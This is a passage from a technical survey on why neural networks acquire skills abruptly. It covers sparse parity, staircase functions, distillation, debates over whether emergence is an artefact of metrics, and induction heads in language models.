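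Ren and colleagues proved that once a neuron has found a direction and reached the right strength, that term approximately disappears from the error, and the remaining neurons learn what is left. The alignment v between a neuron and its direction grows at a rate proportional to v^(q−1), where q measures how complex each term is and is at least 4 in their theorem. This equation has the same form as the one for the disjoint-PolyNet, with q in place of k, so it produces plateaus and sharp jumps. When q = 4 and d = 10,000, v² starts at around 0.0001 and does not reach 0.1 until about 99.9% of the time to the jump has passed.

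If the p-th term has strength p^(−β), with β above 1/2, the network finds it after a time proportional to p^β. The squared error then falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β) until the network runs out of neurons. The theorem thus derives both the separate jumps and the smooth loss curve from ordinary gradient descent. It assumes that the strengths follow a power law, the inputs are normally distributed and the directions are at right angles to one another, so it cannot explain why natural data would have such a structure.

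### Skills that depend on other skills

All the results so far concern skills that do not build on one another. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud and co-authors call this independence a main limitation of multitask sparse parity. They introduce a version in which several control bits can be on at once and the label is the parity of all the selected positions. For example, two three-bit tasks combine into a six-bit parity.

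*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) shows how such a dependence can change the order of learning. A network with 50 hidden neurons had to compute three outputs from every 32-bit string: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. It began to learn the four-bit parity only after mastering both two-bit parities. Every example required all three answers, so differences in frequency cannot explain the delay. The network probably combined its first two answers to get the third, which is much easier than learning a four-bit parity from scratch.

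*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) combines frequency and dependence in one rule. A small gradient step advances a missing skill in proportion to p, the share of examples that need it. The time to acquire the skill is therefore proportional to κ/p, where κ measures its difficulty given what the network has already learned. For instance, a network that can square a number should learn x⁸ more easily, because it can compute x⁸ by squaring three times.

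Minniti and colleagues first tested the rule on 64 independent two-bit parities of equal difficulty. The networks tended to learn the more common parities earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The fall in average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall for the median task. The researchers then built 32 tasks, each combining its own parity with one shared by all the tasks. The two parities are combined using the logical operation NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1.

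On one of these combined tasks, the loss leveled off near half a bit after the network had learned the task's own parity. Half a bit is the lowest average loss possible from knowing that parity alone. When that parity is 0, the answer is always 1, and when it is 1, the answer depends on the shared parity and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The loss fell to zero once the network learned the shared parity too.

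The order of learning also depended on the data. In another experiment, each "child" task combined its own parity with the output of a "parent" task. When the two kinds of task were about equally common, networks learned the parents first. When child tasks were five times as common, networks learned most of them before their parents, probably without using the parent's output. The same skill can therefore have different prerequisites in different training sets. The rule concerns the order in which networks learn skills, however, and its derivation assumes that they learn each one in a jump.

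Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, studied dependence in a setting closer to language. They trained a transformer on an invented language with a grammar and with rules about which words can go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The transformer also had to unscramble sentences and write sentences containing given words. It began to produce grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy in matching subjects, verbs and objects jumped from almost zero to nearly perfect. Soon afterwards, it suddenly improved at both unscrambling sentences and writing them with given words.

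In a later phase, the transformer learned which descriptions fit which things, including combinations it had never seen. Lubana and colleagues model this phase with percolation theory, which describes when a random network becomes connected. In their model, a link joins a thing and a description if the two have occurred together in training. Two things that share a description probably belong to the same class, so a learner can infer new combinations by following a chain of links.

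Suppose there are E things and K descriptions, and each possible link exists with probability p. A thing then has about pK descriptions, each of which leads to about pE other things. Two steps along the links therefore multiply the number of things reached by p²EK. If this number is below 1, chains soon die out and the network consists of small clusters. Above 1, a single cluster connects a large part of the network. The threshold is

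p = 1/√(EK), or about √(EK) links in total.

For a class of 90 things and 1,800 descriptions, about 400 of the 162,000 possible links are enough. If the number of things stays fixed, the number of training steps before the transition should grow as √K, where K is the number of descriptions, so four times as many descriptions should double the number of steps. The transformer's accuracy on descriptions followed this prediction. But the number of steps before it could unscramble descriptive sentences grew as K^1.5, which means eight times as many steps for four times as many descriptions. Lubana and colleagues do not explain this exponent. Their model predicts when the transformer learns the shared structure, but not when it learns a narrower skill that uses it.

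The percolation and quantization models also make different predictions about which skills appear together. In the quantization model, independent skills are learned one by one in order of frequency, whereas in the percolation model, skills that rely on the same structure can improve at nearly the same time even if their frequencies differ. Lubana and colleagues include simultaneous improvement on several tasks in their definition of emergence. By that definition, the jumps in sparse parity would not count as emergence, and neither would those in the original multitask version, where each jump solves only one task.

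## The view that natural tasks give the partial signal parity withholds

Barak and colleagues chose sparse parity to study networks at a known computational limit, so they left out any structure in the inputs that would make the task easier. On the partial-signal view, this choice limits what we can learn about language models from parity. Natural data is full of such structure, and even small changes to the parity task can give a network enough guidance to find the hidden positions quickly.

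### Biased and correlated inputs

Suppose there are three hidden positions and each bit is 0 three quarters of the time, instead of half the time. The label is then 0 in 62.5% of cases when a particular hidden bit is 0, but in only 37.5% when that bit is 1. Each hidden bit now helps predict the label on its own, so a network that has found only one hidden position already scores better than one that has found none.

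The size of this signal is easy to calculate. Write the bits as signs again, and let each sign have mean μ, independently of the others. The label y is the product of the k hidden signs, so its mean is μ^k. As in the gradient calculation, multiplying y by a hidden sign x_i leaves a product of k − 1 signs, which has mean μ^(k−1). The covariance between a hidden bit and the label is therefore

μ^(k−1) − μ · μ^k = μ^(k−1) · (1 − μ²).

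The covariance is zero for an irrelevant bit. For a relevant bit in the example above, where μ = 0.5 and k = 3, it is 0.1875. If the bits are uniformly random, μ = 0 and the signal disappears.

With four hidden positions and μ = 0.5, the covariance is about 0.094. By the same 1/γ² rule, a network can detect it after roughly 114 examples, compared with about 220,000 for the Fourier gap in uniformly random strings of 51 bits. But a fixed bias helps less as k grows. With ten hidden positions, the covariance is only 0.0015, and a network would need nearly half a million examples to detect it.

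Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, showed that only some of the strings have to be biased. They drew a share α of the strings from a distribution with μ = 0.5 and the rest uniformly at random. Their network had one adjustable weight per bit and a built-in module that computed the parity of all the bits whose weights exceeded a threshold. A single step of gradient descent from zero weights raised the hidden bits' weights above the threshold and left the others below it, which solved the task. This works for any positive α if the gradient is accurate enough, though a smaller α requires more accuracy.

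The built-in module makes that network unusually well suited to parity. But Malach and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer network with 128 hidden neurons on 128-bit strings with seven hidden positions. This network learned the task when some of the strings were biased, even though there are about 95 billion ways to choose seven positions from 128.

A signal that guides training can be too weak to notice in the loss. In the same setting, a predictor that only adds up weighted bits can lower the loss from 0.5 by at most α/2. If a tenth of the strings are biased, the loss can fall only to 0.45, and the actual improvement may be far smaller. Yet training identifies the hidden bits from this slight advantage. A flat loss curve is therefore not good evidence that a task offers no partial signal.

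Data can give a partial signal even when no individual bit is biased. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) made half of the strings uniformly random. In the other half, the hidden bits were all 0 or all 1, with equal probability. Each bit was still 0 half the time, but the hidden bits tended to agree. The number of hidden bits was odd, so when they all agreed, the label equaled their shared value. A predictor that copied any one hidden bit would be right 75% of the time. Daniely and Malach proved that gradient descent on a large enough two-layer network learns the parity from such data, and that the first step makes some neurons respond mainly to the hidden bits.

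In another experiment, the network saw a strip of handwritten digit images and had to decide whether the digits' sum was odd or even. With three digits, a network with 512 hidden neurons reached almost 80% accuracy, while linear methods barely beat chance. The images are closer to natural data than strings of bits are, but every digit in the strip counts, so the network doesn't have to search for the relevant ones, which is what makes sparse parity hard.

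These results show that helpful structure in the inputs is enough to make parity easy, but they leave open whether text has the right structure for any particular skill. Words are not uniformly distributed, and neighbouring words are correlated, which helps with a skill only if it makes the relevant features individually informative about the answer.

### Staircase functions and leaps

Partial signal can also come from the target, even when the inputs are uniformly random. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of three hidden signs:

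x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The first function is a parity, and the second is a staircase function, in which each term after the first is the previous term multiplied by one new variable. The staircase function's values range from −3 to 3, and the network learns to predict them by minimising the squared error.

The staircase is easier because each term helps the network find the next variable. As before, the gradient for the weight on bit i depends on how well a neuron's on-off state correlates with the target multiplied by x_i. Multiplying the staircase by x₁ gives

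1 + x₂ + x₂x₃.

The constant 1 gives the network a strong signal from the start, so the weight on x₁ grows quickly. Multiplying the staircase by x₂ gives

x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₁x₃.

This expression contains x₁ on its own. Once a neuron's state depends on x₁, it correlates with this term, and the weight on x₂ begins to grow. The weight on x₃ then grows in the same way. For the parity x₁x₂x₃, multiplying by x₁ leaves only x₂x₃, which gives no signal to a neuron that depends on neither variable.

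Abbe and colleagues proved that very wide two-layer networks that see each example once can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to n only if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. This condition is also sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ meets the condition because the network can find all four variables from the single-variable terms before it has to learn their product. But x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ fails because x₃x₄ adds two new variables at once.

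Their later paper on staircase functions extends this idea to larger steps. The leap of a function is the largest number of new variables that any term introduces when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. A parity of k bits has a leap of k, and the staircase above has a leap of 1. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, the best order adds one variable, then two, then three, so the leap is 3.

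Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a network trained on one new example per step needs about n^(L−1) steps to learn a function with leap L, or about n steps if L is 1. The table applies this rule to three functions of six hidden bits in 100-bit strings, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
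| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | 100 |

Adding one intermediate term reduces the number of steps by a factor of a million, though the function still contains the full six-bit parity. Abbe and colleagues proved the rule only for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, and they had to modify the training method to train one layer at a time and keep the weights within set limits. Their experiments with ordinary training fit the broader conjecture.

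The same idea explains why biased inputs help. Write each biased sign as x_i = μ + u_i, where u_i has mean zero. A parity of three bits then becomes

μ³ + μ² · (u₁ + u₂ + u₃) + μ · (u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃) + u₁u₂u₃.

Every smaller combination of the hidden variables now appears as a separate term, as in a staircase. With μ = 0.5, the single-variable terms account for one seventh of the variance in the labels. A function that is a pure parity on one set of inputs can have terms that are easy to learn first on another, so a task's difficulty depends on the inputs as well as the rule.

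### Easier examples and intermediate steps

A curriculum trains a network on easy examples before hard ones. For parity, strings with few ones work well as the easy examples. Suppose there are ten hidden positions and only 5% of the bits are 1, so that μ = 0.9. The covariance between a hidden bit and the label is then 0.074, about 50 times as large as for μ = 0.5. With the best choice of μ for each k, the covariance falls only in proportion to 1/k, so even long parities give a clear signal.

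Easy examples are not enough by themselves. With three hidden positions and 5% ones, a network could predict 1 whenever any hidden bit is 1, without computing parity. This shortcut fails only when exactly two hidden bits are 1, so it is right more than 99% of the time, compared with 62.5% on uniformly random strings. The network therefore needs harder examples later, but by then it has already found the hidden positions.

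*A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) formalises this kind of training without requiring knowledge of the target to choose the easy examples. It also describes a related experiment in which networks needed fewer examples to learn parities, at least for short strings, when the number of ones in the training strings gradually increased. But the paper also defines a class of functions, the Hamming mixtures, that some curriculum strategies provably cannot learn in any finite number of curriculum steps.

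Natural text contains easy and hard examples of many skills, like the light-switch problems with few or many flips. Language models usually see them mixed together, but a mixture can help too. Malach and colleagues showed this in experiments that mixed biased strings with uniformly random ones throughout training.

Another way to supply a signal is to train the network on the intermediate steps of a solution. Wies and colleagues (2022), Kim and Suzuki (2024) and Wen and colleagues (2024) have analysed this approach for parity. Suppose a training example gives the parity of the first two hidden bits, then of the first three, and so on, and the network can read each correct answer before predicting the next. Each new answer is then the parity of only two bits, the previous answer and one more hidden bit.

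A learner without help has about 1.2 billion sets to consider when six positions are hidden among 100. If it also receives the value of the first hidden bit as a target, it can begin with 100 candidates. In each of the next five steps, it has to find one correct pair among the original bits and the earlier answers, out of at most 5,460 pairs. The whole search covers about 26,000 candidates. The final answer is the same parity, but no step involves more than two unknown positions.

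Textbooks and websites often include the intermediate steps of a solution, and a language model learns to predict these steps along with the answer. This is one of the best reasons to expect natural tasks to be easier than parity, but it applies only when the training text includes the steps the model needs, not just the final answers.

### Learning from a half-trained network

In the previous examples, someone deliberately added the partial signal to the inputs or the labels. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues found in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) that a network that is still learning can also provide this signal, without anyone planning it.

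Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Usually the student learns only from the finished teacher. In progressive distillation, it learns from a series of the teacher's checkpoints, saved during its training and used in order. Developers have used this method because a better teacher does not always produce a better student. Panigrahi and colleagues studied why it helps.

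The teacher had 50,000 hidden neurons and the students had only 100. The task used strings of 100 bits with six hidden positions. Larger networks learn sparse parity in fewer steps, probably because more neurons search for the hidden positions in parallel. But with progressive distillation, the students learned about as fast as a larger network. They learned more slowly from the true labels or from the finished teacher. The same was true of transformers, where the teacher had 32 attention heads (units that each compute their own attention pattern) and the students had four.

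Most of the benefit can come from a single checkpoint. The teacher's accuracy jumped at around 10 million steps, far fewer than the 10 billion in the table above, which ignores constant factors. Panigrahi and colleagues took checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of the jump, at 9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps. Each student trained on one of these checkpoints for a million steps and then on the finished teacher. Only the student that used the middle checkpoint reached 100% accuracy.

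The middle checkpoint helped because its predictions correlated much more strongly with each of the six hidden bits than with any of the other 94. A student could therefore learn which positions mattered by checking how single bits correlated with the teacher's answers. In some runs, combinations of a few bits also provided useful signals. The single-bit correlations faded as the teacher continued to train.

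These correlations must come from the teacher's mistakes. A perfect teacher's answers match the true labels, which don't correlate with any single bit. A half-trained teacher gets some strings wrong, and its errors depend on the hidden bits in a simple way, which is why it was more useful than a perfect teacher.

Panigrahi and colleagues largely ruled out the possibility that part of the benefit came from the teacher's degree of confidence, which carries more information than a bare answer. They adjusted the teacher's outputs to put almost all of the probability on one label, so the students in effect learned from plain answers.

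They also proved that the method needs fewer examples than training on the true labels. The half-trained teacher's predictions have a correlation of at least order 1/k with each hidden bit. The student can detect a correlation of this size after about k² examples, up to a logarithmic factor, and k² is 36 for six hidden positions. Over all of training, the student needs on the order of 2^k · n²/ε² examples, where ε is the target loss. If it learns from the true labels, it needs at least on the order of n^(k−1). A finished teacher could help only through its few remaining errors, and detecting a pattern in those takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. The proof assumes large batches, but the networks in the experiments trained on one example at a time.

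Panigrahi and colleagues then looked for something similar in language. They began by training versions of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, on an artificial grammar that builds sentences from nested phrases. The teacher's loss hardly changed for the first 5% of training, fell quickly during roughly the next 20%, and then declined slowly.

This task has no hidden bits, so the researchers measured how much the teacher relied on nearby words. They hid one word, recorded the teacher's prediction, and then also hid the neighbouring words to see how much the prediction changed. Reliance on the closest neighbours peaked in the middle of the rapid fall, after which the teacher used distant words more. The checkpoint at this peak was also the best single checkpoint for training a student. Students trained by progressive distillation became better at using long contexts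 and at identifying the phrases that make up a sentence.

They found the same three phases when they trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books. The teacher again relied most on nearby words during the rapid fall in loss, and a smaller student filled in missing words more accurately after progressive distillation. This supports the claim that natural language offers partial signal, because a model first improves its predictions by using a word's immediate neighbours and later learns to use longer contexts.

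The comparison with parity is looser for real text. In the parity experiment, the hidden positions are known, so the useful signal is known exactly. On real text, the benefit to the student coincides with reliance on nearby words, but other differences between the checkpoints could also contribute. The measure is also an average over many predictions. It shows an easy-to-hard order in language as a whole, but a rare skill could still require a combination of features that gives no signal until it is complete. The initial flat stretch in the teacher's loss also suggests that plateaus can occur even when partial signal exists.

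### A single step without a signal

Defenders of parity as a model can accept all of these results. They reply that a task may offer plenty of partial signal overall and still contain one step that offers none. The learner improves until it reaches that step and then gets stuck.

The leap measures exactly this, because it depends on the largest step and not on the average. In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 neurons on the target

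x₁ + x₁x₂⋯x₅ + x₁x₂⋯x₉ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄,

using strings of 100 bits. The terms add one, four, four and five new variables. The network learned x₁ after roughly n steps, which removes a quarter of the initial squared error. It then took on the order of n³ steps to learn each of the next two terms and n⁴ to learn the last. The error stayed flat before each of these drops. Early progress on this task gives no hint of the long plateaus that follow.

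Similar experiments with a deeper network used strings of 50, 100, 200 and 400 bits and a target whose largest step added three variables. The plateaus became more prominent as the strings got longer. Language also has a large number of possible features, so even a modest step could take a model a long time to learn.

A step can lack a partial signal without being a parity. If z is a standard normal variable, the function z³ − 3z depends only on z but is uncorrelated with both z and z². Abbe and colleagues trained a five-layer network on this function of one input out of 500, and the loss stayed on a plateau. When they added z to the target, the plateau disappeared. For real-valued features as well as bits, the partial signal depends on whether simpler functions of the relevant inputs correlate with the target.

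Some text contains such steps. The last digit of a modern ISBN, the number that identifies a book, is a check digit calculated from the 12 digits before it. If one of those digits is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, every value of the check digit is equally likely too, so knowing the other 11 doesn't help predict it. But people designed check digits to behave this way, and check digits make up a tiny part of a language model's training data, so their existence doesn't show that steps without a signal matter for the skills people care about.

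To settle the question, researchers would have to measure how common such steps are. They could take a checkpoint of a language model from just before it acquires a skill and collect examples on which it still fails. They would then test whether adding one feature of the text to those the model already represents would measurably reduce its error. If so, the next step offers partial signal. If the error falls only when several new features are used together, the step is like those in parity. By repeating this test on a large and representative sample of skills, researchers could estimate how often each case occurs.

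The leap would be difficult to measure in natural text. It has a precise definition when the inputs are independent and the relevant variables are known, but words in a text depend on one another, and nobody has a complete list of the features a language model could use. Combinations of several features would quickly become too numerous to search, so failing to find a signal would not prove that there was none. Abbe and colleagues left extending their measure to more general inputs for future work. Nobody appears to have measured the leap on a language model's training data, so there is no good estimate of what share of natural skills contain a step that gives as little partial signal as parity.

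## The view that the suddenness lies in the measurement

Schaeffer and colleagues question whether language models acquire some skills suddenly, which the views described so far accept and try to explain. They argue that a model's chance of getting each token right can improve smoothly with size while its reported score jumps, because many scoring methods give no credit unless the whole answer is correct.

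### How a smooth improvement becomes a jump

Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 tokens are correct, an exact match, is p²⁰, while the average number of wrong tokens is 20 · (1 − p).

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens, on average | Exact match | Natural logarithm of exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
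| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% | −13.9 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% | −4.5 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% | −2.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% | −0.2 |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the number of wrong tokens falls by more than half, but the exact-match score reaches only 1%. It then climbs to 82% as accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.99.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters N. The chance of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so the chance of getting L tokens right is

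e^(−L · loss), with loss = (N/c)^α and α negative.

For example, suppose a model with a billion parameters has a loss of 0.4 per token, and the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size. Accuracy per token then rises from 67% to 82%, 90% and 95% as the model grows to a trillion parameters. The exact-match score on 20 tokens rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14% and 37%, even though the loss falls at the same steady rate throughout.

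A small test set makes the effect worse. The billion-parameter model in this example would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, so it would appear to lack the skill. If researchers also test only a few large models, the graph will have a wide gap where the score is rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not really independent. When a model adds two numbers, for instance, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. They use the formula to show what shape the curve should have, and then check it against real models.

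### The evidence from published jumps

The first check tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits. Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. On this score, the models improved smoothly with size.

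Four models are a small sample for judging smoothness. Edit distance can also reward a model that lacks the skill being tested, since one that only estimates the size of a sum may get its first digits right without being able to carry. A second result avoids this problem because it uses the original metric, exact match. When the researchers generated more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

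They also analysed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, for which researchers had already published lists of emergent abilities. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a hand-annotated list, exact match and multiple-choice grade together accounted for more than 92% of the claimed abilities. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

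The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, because a widely used metric will appear in more findings of every kind. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways. They also tested the explanation on Google's LaMDA models, choosing tasks that looked emergent under multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

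Chance could also account for some claims. With 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are about 88,000 combinations to search for a jump (the paper puts the number at around a million).

Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose. Small image classifiers gradually became more accurate at recognising handwritten digits as they grew. When the researchers gave a point only for getting, say, ten digits in a row right, the same classifiers seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. This proves that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the published ones.

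Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give credit for partly correct text (BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT), and the tasks still looked emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and the version of ROUGE in BIG-Bench are also sharp metrics. An entirely correct short answer can get a BLEU score of zero, because the score depends on matching sequences of four words. They do not address BLEURT in their reply.

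Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper makes a weaker claim, that some published abilities appear to be artefacts, and explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Probabilities and their logarithms

A skill can appear suddenly on one continuous metric and gradually on another. Suppose each tenfold increase in training computation multiplies the probability of a correct answer by ten, from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1%, 10% and almost 100%. On a linear scale, the first three values look like zero and the last step looks like a leap, but the logarithm of the probability rises by the same amount at every step.

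The Brier score is also continuous, but it depends on the probability itself. Its simplest form is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct answer, which in this example would fall from 0.9998 to 0.998, 0.98, 0.81 and almost zero. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists both cross-entropy loss and token-level probability as measures that follow a smooth curve. But cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it can improve steadily while the probability seems to leap.

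The choice between plotting the probability of success and plotting its logarithm depends on the purpose. The logarithm is better for forecasting, because it distinguishes a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts from one that succeeds once in 1,000. Both models are useless to most users, and the probability reflects this because it is close to zero for both. A skill that improves gradually on the forecaster's logarithmic scale can therefore still appear suddenly to users.

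### Why a new metric does not rescue parity

The measurement argument assumes that a model's loss on the task itself falls smoothly. Scaling laws support this assumption only for the average loss over all text, and multitask sparse parity shows that an average loss can fall smoothly even when the losses on individual tasks drop suddenly.

The assumption fails on a single parity task, because the loss stays flat along with the accuracy. Barak and colleagues used three continuous losses in their experiments, including cross-entropy.

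Taking logarithms does not help either. Logarithms magnify differences between probabilities near zero, but a network that has learned nothing about the hidden positions gives the correct label a probability of one half. Near one half, small changes in a probability produce almost proportional changes in its logarithm. If a network's predictions have a correlation of ρ with the label and it is equally confident in all of them, its cross-entropy is at most about ρ²/2 below the chance value of 0.693. In the simplified four-block network described earlier, ρ is about 0.0006 after three quarters of the training time, so the loss could have fallen by no more than 0.0000002.

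The other remedy, a larger test set, would work in principle. In the same network, ρ rises from 0.00004 to 0.0006 in those three quarters of the time, and a graph of its logarithm would show this fifteenfold rise clearly. But detecting a correlation of 0.00004 takes around 600 million test strings. Barak and colleagues tested their networks on 8,192, enough to detect an accuracy about one percentage point above chance.

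Sparse parity is therefore an example of a jump that remains under any ordinary change of metric. This does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who were writing about families of trained language models. They distinguish emergent abilities from grokking partly because grokking happens within a single model, and they cite the parity paper as work on grokking. Only measurements on language models can show whether any of their skills also jump under every ordinary metric.

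### Thresholds in the pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted benchmark scores against a model's pretraining loss, its average loss on the text it trains on, instead of against its size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss, but often scored differently when they had been trained with the same amount of computation.

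On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose gradually. Those four are two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, along with GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and its Chinese translation.

A threshold in the loss can produce emergence across scale. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss falls with the number of parameters as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the part that no increase in size removes and α is now positive. It drops below a threshold η when

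N > N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Smaller models then score at chance and larger ones above it. More training data lowers the loss at every size, so a smaller model can acquire the skill. This may be one reason different model families seem to acquire a skill at different sizes.

Du and colleagues then tested whether the thresholds on the two exams came from the metric. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the task.

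Because each of the four options is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model looks twice as good, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of skill, and the models did not get below it until they reached the threshold.

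Du and colleagues make the same objection to the LaMDA graphs. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smooth curves mostly show models improving while still scoring worse than chance. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that the debate has moved from whether a metric is continuous to how its values compare with the task's baseline.

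This is the best evidence here against the view that measurement alone explains the suddenness, but it is evidence of a flat stretch more than of a jump. Scores rose gradually after the threshold, whereas the accuracy of a network that solves parity rises suddenly. The flat stretch still matters for forecasting, because extending the curve from models above the threshold would predict no improvement.

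Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics only on the exams and scored the mathematical problems by exact match, so the thresholds on those problems could still come from the metric. On the exams, a model has to learn the multiple-choice format as well as the subject matter. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the jump on MMLU to learning the format, although in their own experiments the runs still formed two groups under a continuous loss. Learning the format could explain why an English and a Chinese exam have the same threshold, but not why the word problems share it.

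The value 2.2 has no general meaning. Pretraining loss depends on the text and on how developers divide it into tokens, so a threshold measured on one family of models does not necessarily hold for another.

### Why benchmark scores remain hard to predict

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that continuous metrics often do not make capabilities predictable, which suggests that sharp metrics are not the only obstacle. Schaeffer and two of his co-authors also wrote the 2023 paper.

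"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" traces how multiple-choice scores are calculated, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. The calculation starts from the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the correct option, and converts this into a probability. It then divides that probability by the total probability of all the options. Accuracy depends on whether the correct option has the largest share.

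For each question, the researchers measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step. Converting the log probability into a probability did not change the rank correlations, because it kept the models in the same order. After the comparison with the other answer options, only 40% of questions still had a correlation above 0.75, and the share was even lower for accuracy.

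Predictability is lost because of the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it gives each of three wrong options 0.2, but wrongly if it gives one of them the remaining 0.6. The probability on the wrong options usually grows with computation too, and it can vary by several orders of magnitude between cases where the correct option has the same probability. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so it did not restore the lost correlation.

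This result qualifies the advice to use continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer is predictable, but it alone does not show whether the model will choose that answer. Du and colleagues similarly point out that in earlier research, where the probability of correct options rose smoothly during training, the probability of wrong options rose at the same time, and the two separated only near the end.

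Predicting scores from the pretraining loss also has problems. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the usual assumption that one average loss is enough to predict performance on every task, and proposes a network that predicts scores from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores.

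Other results are more encouraging. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a 2024 method that measures a model's chance of solving each problem so precisely that results from small models can predict those of larger ones. It needs a lot of computation and works only on problems whose answers a program can verify. The same paper reports that, in experiments with 25 training datasets, continuous metrics based on likelihood made several benchmarks, including MMLU, over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target computation. Such methods depend on small models showing at least a trace of the skill in their outputs, and on a parity plateau that trace can be too faint for any practical test to detect.

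## Whether language models acquire skills as abruptly as parity learners

Language models, like parity networks, sometimes improve suddenly within a training run. But some of these improvements take much longer than a parity network's, and most of a language model's individual predictions seem to improve gradually.

Training runs differ greatly in length, so comparing the speed of changes requires a common measure. One option is to divide the duration of a change by the total training time up to the end of that change. A change that runs from step 500 to step 1,000 has a share of 50%, however long training continues afterwards. In the simplified four-block parity network, almost all of the fall in error comes in the last 4% of the training time up to the end of the fall.

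### Changes large enough to show in the average loss

Some skills affect so much text that learning them visibly alters a model's average loss. One of these is in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

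In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. At 0.15 nats, a model gives the correct 500th token about 16% more probability than the correct 50th token, on a geometric average, and at 0.4 nats about 49% more. Olsson and colleagues estimate that over 75% of the models' final in-context learning formed between these two points in training.

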